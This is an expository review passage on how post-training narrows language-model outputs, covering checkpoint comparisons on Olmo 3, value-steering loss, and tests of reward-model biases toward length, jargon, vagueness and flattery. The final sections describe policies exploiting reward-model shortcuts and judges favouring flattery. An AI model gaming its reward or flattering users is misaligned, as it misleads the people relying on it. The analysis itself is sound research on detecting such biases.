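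Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compares time to. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. The two-cluster description of the models was therefore wrong, but their answers were heavily concentrated on one idea. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested on newer models, so the example overstates the general problem. Nobody knows how many people would have chosen a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but dropped it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

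### Comparisons before and after post-training

*NoveltyBench* and *Artificial Hivemind* show that finished models repeat themselves, but not that post-training is the cause. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its numbers were closer to uniform by roughly a factor of ten on a standard measure. The pattern persisted when West and Potts adjusted for temperature. This gives some support to the claim in *Generative AI mode collapse*, a commentary without data of its own, that changing the temperature does little to increase variety after preference tuning.

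A computer can generate random numbers without a language model, so West and Potts also tested games that reward unpredictability. In one, the model chose a hiding place, and an opponent with access to the model's probabilities searched the most likely spot. A model that hid at random would win about 86% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5% of the time, and its post-trained versions won between 31% and 53%.

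They then held small poetry contests on four topics, each with five poems from the base model and five from each of two post-trained versions. People compared the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant one. Overall, readers preferred a post-trained model's poem in three of the four. Across all the poems, preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would therefore do little to preserve originality. However, the contests used only 60 poems, so the exact correlations are unreliable.

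Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, distinguished a varied group from one person whose answers change. They gave models many personas and asked each persona the same questions twice, such as which colour it associated with the word "chalk". They then compared the variation between personas with the variation within each one. If the two are equal, the group amounts to copies of one uncertain person. In five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the versions with preference tuning generally had less of this group diversity than their counterparts without it, and no model reached the human level. Most of those counterparts had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of post-training as a whole.

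The best counterargument is that these comparisons don't account for quality. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, gave Llama models 108 programming tasks that described only the input, so the models could decide what the program should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. The study needed no judge because it counted a program as valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and counted two valid programs as different if any of their outputs differed.

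Preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning. But among valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models with only supervised fine-tuning. The two results are compatible. Suppose one model writes 32 programs, and 8 of them run, all different. Another model also writes 32, and 28 run, but only 16 of those are different. The second model repeats itself more but still produces twice as many distinct programs that run.

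The same researchers found a similar advantage on 100 creative writing prompts, but this evidence is weaker. An LLM judge scored the stories' quality and similarity. The preference-tuned models' stories were much more alike than the base models', and the preference-tuned models came out ahead only after weighting for quality. If the judge favours the polished style that post-training produces, as LLM judges may, the weighting exaggerates the advantage. A novelist who is happy to discard bad drafts would also care more about how different the best drafts are than about what share are good.

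Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, offer another explanation for part of the apparent loss of variety. They find that post-trained models write longer answers, each covering the range of information that a base model spreads over many answers. Suppose a base model is asked whether a city should ban cars, and argues for a ban in half its answers and against it in the other half. If a post-trained model sets out both sides every time, its answers are more alike, but each reader learns more. An evaluator can check for this by listing the points made across many of the base model's answers and counting how many appear in a single post-trained answer. The explanation suits advice and policy questions better than fiction, because a single story can't combine many alternative plots.

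### Teaching materials and character names

Two studies from November 2026 measured variety in terms specific to their subject, which makes the results easier to interpret than an embedding score. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six models write mathematics problems and comments on students' essays. They compared the results with 1,477 problems from a well-regarded school curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. They removed unacceptable items, such as unsolvable problems, from both sets. Then they masked superficial details, such as the names and numbers in a problem, because a model can change these without changing the exercise.

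On average, the models' materials were 51% more similar to one another than the human ones were, as measured by embeddings. A more informative result is that the most common kinds of exercise in the human materials were even more common in the models'. About 49% of the human problems asked for a calculation, compared with 81% of the models'. Problems that asked students to analyse someone else's reasoning made up less than 1% of the models' output. In essay comments, the share of direct corrections was 25% among teachers and 56% among models.

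Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on the human materials. Average embedding similarity fell by about 21%, but calculation and construction tasks still made up 96% of the acceptable problems. Anyone who measured variety only with embeddings would have reported a substantial recovery. The study included no base models, so it can't show how much of the original gap came from post-training.

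The other study, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, covers 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Its main measure is the probability that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories share a name:

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the total number of named characters. With ordinary prompts the probability averaged 7.3%, about the same as if a model chose evenly among 14 names. In French, "Leo" accounted for 16.6% of the models' characters but only 0.7% of births in the civil register. Novelists don't choose names in proportion to births, but they seldom use Leo this often.

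The researchers then told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names. Those names nearly vanished, but new ones took their place. One Gemma model, for example, called 44 characters "Hemlock". In English, the share of characters whose names appear in official records fell from 52% to 20%. A generic instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. Counting only the forbidden names would have made the ban look like a success, so a measure of variety should not depend on a fixed list of clichés.

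### A narrow default or a lost ability

Suppose a model suggests a museum whenever someone asks for ideas for a day out. If it suggests a good walk when the user mentions wanting fresh air, it has a narrow default, and a better prompt solves the problem. If it still suggests a museum, or suggests a poor walk, it has lost the ability to offer a good alternative. Sampling answers to a neutral prompt doesn't distinguish these cases. An evaluator also has to ask for something different, then request a specific alternative to see whether the model can supply it.

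Several results suggest that models can give much more varied answers than they do by default. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro for a new answer while keeping their earlier answers in the conversation. All three roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. Paraphrasing the prompt or telling the models to be original helped only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts to ask for unexpected metaphors. This reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, though the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cut the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4% without any training. They had the model propose five sets of names for each story and used a program to reject names that the model had already used too often.

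But post-training can also damage the ability itself. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a disagreement about values and tested whether they could still take the other side. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained a separate copy of each model towards each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on the GPT model and RLHF on the Llama model.

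At regular points in training, they gave each model three tests on questions that it had not seen:

- **Default:** the model chose between the two actions with no hint about which values to apply.
- **Steering:** the prompt described one side's values and told the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as a success only if the model could follow both sides.
- **Recognition:** the prompt described one side's values and asked which action matched them.

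With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly every question. At first they followed instructions to take either side, but as training continued they increasingly gave the trained side's answer regardless of the prompt. This happened even on topics the researchers had kept out of training, such as work and family. It happened with all three training methods, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse.

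Recognition fell along with steering. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify which action matched the requested values. On a smaller group, it identified the right action but still chose the other one. To test the connection, the researchers took Llama 3.1 models whose scores on both tests had dropped to almost zero and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90%, and the models largely kept their trained default. This doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the steering failures, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording and practice on one may have helped with the other.

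The training was also far more one-sided than a commercial model's, which mixes many goals, and it used only multiple-choice questions. When the models answered in their own words, steering declined later than it did on multiple-choice questions, and some models could still argue for a side after they had stopped selecting its answer. A developer who tests only with multiple-choice questions may therefore conclude too early that a model has lost an ability.

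## Finding the training stage that causes the loss

Developers usually save a copy of a model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. If variety has fallen, they can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see at which stage it began to fall. This comparison can point to the wrong stage, because checkpoints often differ in the kinds of prompts they were trained on, the length of their answers and their training history.

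### The dispute over text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early post by the AI safety company Conjecture, described extreme narrowing in the outputs of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, the model strongly favoured 97. The post's original title attributed this to RLHF, but *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* later reported that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. OpenAI had used a form of SFT, fine-tuning the model on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had given top marks.

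A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not strongly favor 97. Across four prompts for a random number, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the two post-trained models. The post suggested that RLHF's KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty.

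Commenters pointed out that the post had used the older davinci as the base model, although both post-trained models came from code-davinci-002, and the comparison was changed. Another commenter objected to measuring only the next token, because a model can choose its words unpredictably and still end every story with a wedding party. He had found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's. Results from a few prompts asking for a number can't rule out RLHF as a cause, but they suggest that SFT can narrow a model's answers without reinforcement learning.

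*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) was an early systematic comparison of the stages. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), the study found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for the same prompt and across prompts, but found no meaningful difference on instruction-following. A developer who tested only one of these tasks would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

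### Making checkpoints comparable

The hardest comparison is between the base model and the first post-trained checkpoint, because a base model continues text while later checkpoints take requests in a chat format. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which asked models for one-word answers, notes that part of the change from base to SFT is learning to answer at all. If half of a base model's outputs ignore the question, they will look varied, but that variety isn't useful.

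*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the prompt affects variation in style. Four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continued published short stories. The base model received only the opening of each story, while the others also received an instruction to continue it in the same style. When the researchers gave the base model the same instruction as plain text, the variation in style between its continuations of stories from *The New Yorker* fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times. The final post-trained model was at 0.37 times. The prompt therefore accounted for nearly nine tenths of the apparent loss on these stories. On two other collections of stories, the instruction made almost no difference, so this check has to be repeated for each kind of task.

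Length can distort the same comparison. The base model's *New Yorker* continuations averaged 12 sentences, against 43 for the final model. Li and colleagues describe a continuation's style by averaging over its sentences, and averages over fewer sentences vary more by chance. When they based every average on eight sentences, the base model's variation fell from about 6 times the human level to 2.5 times. Later checkpoints remained well below the human level, so length explained only part of the difference.

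Sampling settings are easier to deal with. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used a temperature of 0.6 for every checkpoint, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. They also tested the base model at its recommended settings and found that the shared settings had lowered its variety by about 11%, which was small compared with the losses they measured later. If the drop had been large, they would have needed to report both comparisons.

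Test leakage can also look like narrowing, because a model that has memorised a published solution may repeat it every time. Karouzos and colleagues searched the training data for sequences of 13 words or symbols from the tests. In one fine-tuning set, matches covered 30% of the text of HumanEval, a programming test, but almost none of the text of the story prompts. The losses followed similar patterns on the tasks with little overlap, so memorisation is unlikely to be a general explanation.

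### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at 7 billion parameters. All of them descend from one base model, through three lines of training:

- **Think** learned to reason before answering. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed.
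- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same three stages, with SFT data from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each checkpoint generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts. The researchers removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure of variety was the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which is near 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

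| Task | Think: SFT, DPO, RL | Kept | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RL | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | −80, −6, +6 | 20% | −37, −44, 0 | 18% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64, −6, 0 | 30% | −39, +21, −37 | 45% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56, −6, −1 | 37% | −49, −9, −4 | 37% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75, −3, +1 | 22% | −65, −11, −1 | 22% |
| Real users' requests (WildBench) | −52, −2, +6 | 52% | −61, −2, −1 | 35% |
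| Average of all 15 tasks | −62, −4, +4 | 38% | −38, −23, −5 | 34% |

On average, Think lost 62% of its variety at SFT, while Instruct lost 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since Think's two teachers offer a narrower range of answers to imitate. But SFT caused most of the loss in both lines on stories, contested values and real users' requests. DPO's large average share in Instruct comes mainly from summaries, mathematics, factual questions and predicting what code will do.

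The lines differ in their starting checkpoints as well as their data. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, rather than from the base model. This second round of fine-tuning restored some variety, reducing the loss to 38%. The 38% therefore doesn't measure how much variety the base model would lose if it were fine-tuned directly on Instruct's data.

A stage's share also depends on how much earlier stages left for it to remove. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that Instruct had left, or 37%, and 4 of Think's remaining 38, or 11%. By this measure, DPO's effect was about three and a half times as large in Instruct as in Think, compared with nearly six times when measured in points. These percentages still don't show what DPO would do if applied directly to a base model.

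The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. This does not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of the loss, because most of these models had barely changed in other ways either. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. One variant trained on code was an exception, raising its HumanEval score from 1.6% to 66.5% while its answers stayed about as varied as the base model's. However, the base model's score of 1.6% suggests that it was often failing to present its code in a usable form.

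Story writing shows the sharpest conflict between quality and variety. The final Think and Instruct models each beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons, but the average distance between their stories fell by 63%. By the Vendi score, 16 stories from the base model amounted to 6.9 different ones, while 16 from either final model amounted to about 2.6. The wording of the stories became more varied, so a measure based on words alone would have shown an increase in variety.

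The 97% win rate calls for some caution because the judge was a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers prompted the base model. If the base model often failed to write a story, beating it would be easy. Most of the improvement also came by the end of SFT, when Instruct was already winning 93% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models, which had no training on stories, won about half of their comparisons and kept all of the variety.

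Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were alike because it reasons first, by making the model skip its reasoning. Variety did not recover on most tasks, but it clearly rose for summaries, even though the paper concludes that it did not recover on any task. On one set of news articles, the average distance rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the added variety was probably error. Still, a developer should test the answer format separately before attributing the whole loss to training.

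### Errors removed and alternatives lost

Some losses of variety are improvements. Suppose a base model answers a problem 16 times. Eight answers are wrong, each in its own way, and eight are right, using two methods. If the trained model gives 16 right answers that still use both methods, it has lost only its mistakes. If all 16 use the same method, it has also lost a valid way to solve the problem.

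Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. Dividing the fall in variety among correct answers by the fall among all answers gives the share of the loss that removing errors does not explain. The last column below shows this share for the final Instruct model, calculated from the paper's averages.

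| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share not explained by removing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
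| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's summary gives 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. Most are close to the table's figures, but the MBPP figure is not, and 38% may instead be the share that removing errors explains. A comparison of the programs' structure supports the table's higher figure for MBPP. Among correct programs, the average structural difference fell from 0.93 to 0.69 on MBPP and stayed at 0.59 on HumanEval.

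The HumanEval result is the least certain because the base model solved few problems. Its accuracy is 1.6% in one of the paper's tables and 18% in another. The lower figure comes with a success rate of 14% within 16 tries, which would leave at most 23 problems with any correct answers. The averages for correct answers may also cover different problems for each model, since a problem counts toward a model's average only if that model solves it at least twice. The base model's correct answers would then come mostly from easier problems, which may be solvable in fewer ways.

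Even so, the split shows that lost variety is mostly harmless quality control on HumanEval, but mostly not on IFEval. The split can't be calculated for stories or advice.

The researchers then looked at majority voting, which submits the most common of several answers. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. They explain Think's small gain by saying that 16 nearly identical answers add no information. But Think was already right 93% of the time, and no model solved more than 97% of the problems in 16 tries, so voting could have raised Think's accuracy by only a few points.

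A fairer comparison uses two models that each solved about 49% of the algebra problems. RL-Zero's mathematics model had twice as much variety among its correct answers as Think without its reasoning, and it gained 15 points from voting, while Think gained 7. Voting helps when wrong answers are scattered, and a model that varies its methods probably scatters its mistakes too. Variety among correct answers is unlikely to help directly, since different methods that reach the same result count as votes for the same answer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made the models slightly less accurate because their mistakes tended to be the same.

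### A different culprit in fiction

Li and colleagues' study of story continuations also compares the stages, and it assigns the blame differently. They cut 3,353 published stories at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had each checkpoint write five continuations from each point. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and the rest from a writing workshop and a public website. The results for *The New Yorker* were:

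| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Variation in style among five continuations (base = 1) | – | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The first measure tracks how much the change in meaning from one sentence to the next varies in size. It is high when a story stays with one subject and then jumps, and low when the changes are all about the same size. The final model's changes were slightly larger on average than those of human writers, but more uniform. This measure describes movement within a story, and only the last row measures narrowing.

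By that measure, DPO caused most of the loss, but in Karouzos and colleagues' story test, SFT caused most of it. Both studies followed an Instruct line of Olmo 3, but Li and colleagues used a larger model, a higher temperature and a different task. They also measured style, while Karouzos and colleagues measured meaning. On a related measure, the average distance between pairs of continuations, SFT raised variety by 14% before DPO cut it. The stage that causes the most loss may therefore depend on the kind of variety being measured.

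Li and colleagues' evidence is more reliable for the drop from SFT to DPO, because those two checkpoints received the same prompt and wrote continuations of more similar length. Their results for the base model are less reliable, for the reasons given above. In three other model families, they compared only the base and finished models. Conflict and surprise became less common in all three, but that comparison can't show which training stage was responsible.

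Li and colleagues reject the idea that post-training merely restrains an overwrought base model, as a good editor would. One reason they give is that the final model ended up further from human writing than the base model on each emotional measure, but their figures support this only for neutral sentences. Conflict ended up closer to the human level, going from 27 points above it to 12 points below. Their better argument is that the final model wrote much the same way whichever collection it was continuing, even though *The New Yorker* has professional editors and its stories differ greatly from the amateur ones. The gap between the three collections in the share of sentences showing conflict or surprise shrank from 17.8 points to 3.3. We don't know whether readers would notice, because the study had no readers and relied on an emotion classifier that was right about two thirds of the time.

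### Method or data

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when a model loses variety and how sharply. Their results fit this, but Think and Instruct ended with almost the same amount of variety, 38% and 34%. If broader data only delay the loss, something else must set the final level. The researchers suspect the training objectives, and preference objectives do tend to concentrate probability on the highest-scoring answers. But the researchers didn't vary either the data or the objective on its own, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

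Skobelev and colleagues tested SFT more directly by fine-tuning models on answers from many people. They measured how often two answers to the same question match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question and 20% answer no. Two people's answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If a model answers yes 95% of the time, two of its answers match 90.5% of the time. The ratio is 1.33, so the model's answers vary too little. A model that answers yes half the time has a ratio of 0.74, so its answers vary too much.

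They fine-tuned four small post-trained models on answers to three large opinion surveys. At the start, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. The researchers repeated the test with human-written programs, comparing the programs' structure. Two models began with too much variety and two with too little, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

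Fine-tuning on a small dataset could increase repetition. One model began close to the human level on the surveys, but its ratio rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning on one of them, then fell as it trained on more data. According to the paper's theory, a model can repeat answers too much or too little. Random differences between training runs and systematic errors in the model's probabilities both increase repetition, but putting too little probability on the answers that people favour reduces it and can outweigh both.

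The researchers also prove a limit on the error that remains:

|match rate of people − match rate of model| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the people it imitates. If people choose evenly among five answers, two people will give the same answer 20% of the time. With a divergence of 0.01, two of the model's answers must match between 10% and 30% of the time, as they would with about 3 to 10 equally likely answers. This range narrows towards the human rate as the model imitates people more closely.

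SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to make a model less varied than its training data. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' suspicion that narrow data causes the loss, because a model that closely imitates two teachers should be about as varied as those teachers. It doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause, since preference tuning has a different objective. The evidence also comes from survey answers and short programs, and fine-tuning data seldom includes thousands of people's answers to the same question.

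Dierking and colleagues found that models lost the ability to take either side of a value disagreement after SFT, DPO and RLHF alike, which also suggests that the data caused the loss. The preferred answer took the same side in every DPO pair, and the DPO runs had no earlier one-sided SFT that could have caused the loss. One-sided data can therefore cause this loss whichever training method is used, at least on multiple-choice questions.

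*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were already strikingly similar after SFT, and suggests that some of the sameness may begin before post-training. *The One-Word Census* has more specific evidence. It gave 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer, then examined the training stages of several open models. Given a short list of popular answers, base models already ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. In one 32-billion-parameter model, SFT left that rate at 68% but raised the top answer's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58. This suggests that pretraining largely determines which answer a model favours, and post-training makes the model choose it more often.

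The word "serendipity" is an exception. When the researchers asked the same model to pick a word, its base version never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers. The word appeared during post-training, then fell to 7% of answers after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. It is rare in the post-training data, so counting words there would not have predicted its brief popularity.

A developer with access to the data can separate these causes without retraining the whole model. The developer can have the teachers that wrote the SFT examples answer the same prompts several times, then compare the variety of their answers with that of the fine-tuned model's. If the two are about equal, the model has copied narrow data. If the model's answers are much less varied, the amount of data or the training procedure is a more likely cause. For DPO, the developer can return to the SFT checkpoint and run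 two short trials on the same prompts, one using DPO on the preference pairs and the other using SFT on only the preferred answers. If both trials lose the same variety, the preferred answers are probably too alike. If only the DPO trial loses it, the DPO objective is the more likely cause.

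## Testing the reward model for bias

If preference tuning has made a model's answers worse, the reward model may be at fault, because the language model learns to write whatever scores highly. Reward models often score answers higher for length, formatting or flattery. A developer can detect such a bias by comparing the scores of paired answers that differ in only one feature. Correcting one bias can create another.

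### How a reward model learns a shortcut

Suppose people choose the longer answer in 550 of 1,000 training pairs, perhaps because longer answers tend to contain more information. A reward model can then reduce its training error by scoring long answers higher, whether or not the extra text is useful. If it learned only from length, the score gap between long and short answers that best fits these pairs would be log(550/450), or about 0.2 points.

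Reinforcement learning amplifies this slight preference. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy is:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Dividing the reward by a small β greatly magnifies small reward gaps. If the starting model writes long answers half the time, the best policy at β = 1 writes them 55% of the time, as often as people chose them. At β = 0.1 the share is 88%, and at β = 0.04 it is over 99%.

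Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect in 7-billion-parameter Llama models, using β = 0.04. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, so that no gain within a bin could come from a large change in length. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length, then had a panel of language models compare these models' answers with the starting model's.

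| Training data | Mean tokens, before → after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is less certain than it looks, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same length bins. With a KL penalty three times as large, which kept answer lengths closer to those before training, the share was 15%. The judges may also have favoured longer answers, but that doesn't fully explain the last column. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave answers that averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. Training on length alone gave shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens,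 that won 56%, so it must have changed the answers in other ways that the judges liked.

Singhal and colleagues blamed the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned mostly to reward length. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation between length and reward. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since curated training data to remove the preference for long answers. Some newer reward models instead favor short answers.

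### Pairs that differ in one feature

A correlation between length and reward doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may be better. In a stricter test, the developer changes a single feature of an answer and scores both versions. The developer then shows the same pairs to people, because some features deserve a higher score.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features in this way: length, structure such as lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions and rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature. They then had it rewrite the exaggerated version to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. They used the second rewrite instead of the original answer because rewriting can also change the tone or fix a mistake. Three people judged each pair. They were online workers for four of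 the features and the researchers themselves for vagueness, where the questions required knowledge of language research.

For each feature, the researchers measured how often the reward model chose the exaggerated version and compared this with how often people did. They also measured the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the majority of people. Both measures are necessary, because a reward model and a group of people could each choose the flattering answer half the time and still disagree on every pair.

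Averaged over four reward models, the results were:

- **Length:** the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people 33.7%.
- **Jargon:** the reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people 20.9%. A rate below 50% can therefore still indicate a bias.
- **Structure:** the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often. The two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs.
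- **Vagueness:** the reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half the pairs.
- **Flattery:** the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs.

A developer who assumed that every preference for lists was a bias would have removed something people wanted. Flattery was a bigger problem for three LLM judges, which chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

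The human verdicts are also noisy. The agreement figures from Bharadwaj and colleagues imply that the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six length pairs and one in five flattery pairs. No reward model could match such votes perfectly. It is also hard to change only one feature of an answer. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer about exercise also mentions jogging, cortisol and a daily target of 30 minutes, which adds information and jargon. Evaluators should read a sample of the pairs before trusting the scores.

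The next step is to look for the bias in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train their reward models. When only one answer was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The jargon figure is a slight imbalance like the one in the example above. In natural pairs, jargon may accompany real expertise, which would explain why people chose it there but rejected it when it was the only difference.

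Developers can also trace a bias to individual labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each training pair increased a reward model's error on a small set of trusted pairs. To look for length bias, they used trusted pairs in which the better answer was also concise. They tested the method by reversing about 6.6% of the labels in a set of 15,000 pairs so that the longer answer won. The method was better than GPT-4o at finding the reversed labels. In Anthropic's original data, human annotators judged 47 of 100 pairs flagged by the method to be mislabelled. The error rate in the whole dataset is probably much lower, because the method flagged only pairs that looked suspicious.

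### Corrections that go too far

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by adding training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of these for each feature changed the four reward models as follows, in percentage points:

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
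|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

The reward models' preferences moved clearly closer to people's only on vagueness and jargon. On length, the models chose the longer version less often but did not reliably agree with people more. Because the method puts the feature only in the losing answer, it teaches the reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. That works for vagueness, which people seldom want, but not for structure, which they usually do. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) instead generates pairs meant to separate the quality of the content from its wordiness, which should reduce the risk of teaching the model to penalise length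 itself.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found signs of over-correction in widely used reward models. For each problem in a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they collected a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171, then had a language model expand the correct answer to about 477. A reward model that judged answers by correctness should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not it has been expanded. They also tested a correction of their own, described below.

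| Reward model | Short right answer preferred to wrong one | Long right answer preferred to wrong one | Long right answer preferred, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The old DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of about the same length, and it preferred longer answers. The four newer models were trained on data curated to avoid that preference, and all of them penalised length. AllenAI's model chose a shorter wrong answer over a long correct one 44% of the time. A small model wrote the expanded answers, so some may have contained new mistakes. The comparison also doesn't show that the curation caused the penalty, because there are no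 versions of the same reward models trained without the curation.

An ordinary correlation between answer length and reward would not have revealed the problem. On a general benchmark, AllenAI's reward model tended to give longer answers higher rewards (a rank correlation of 0.37), probably in part because those answers were better.

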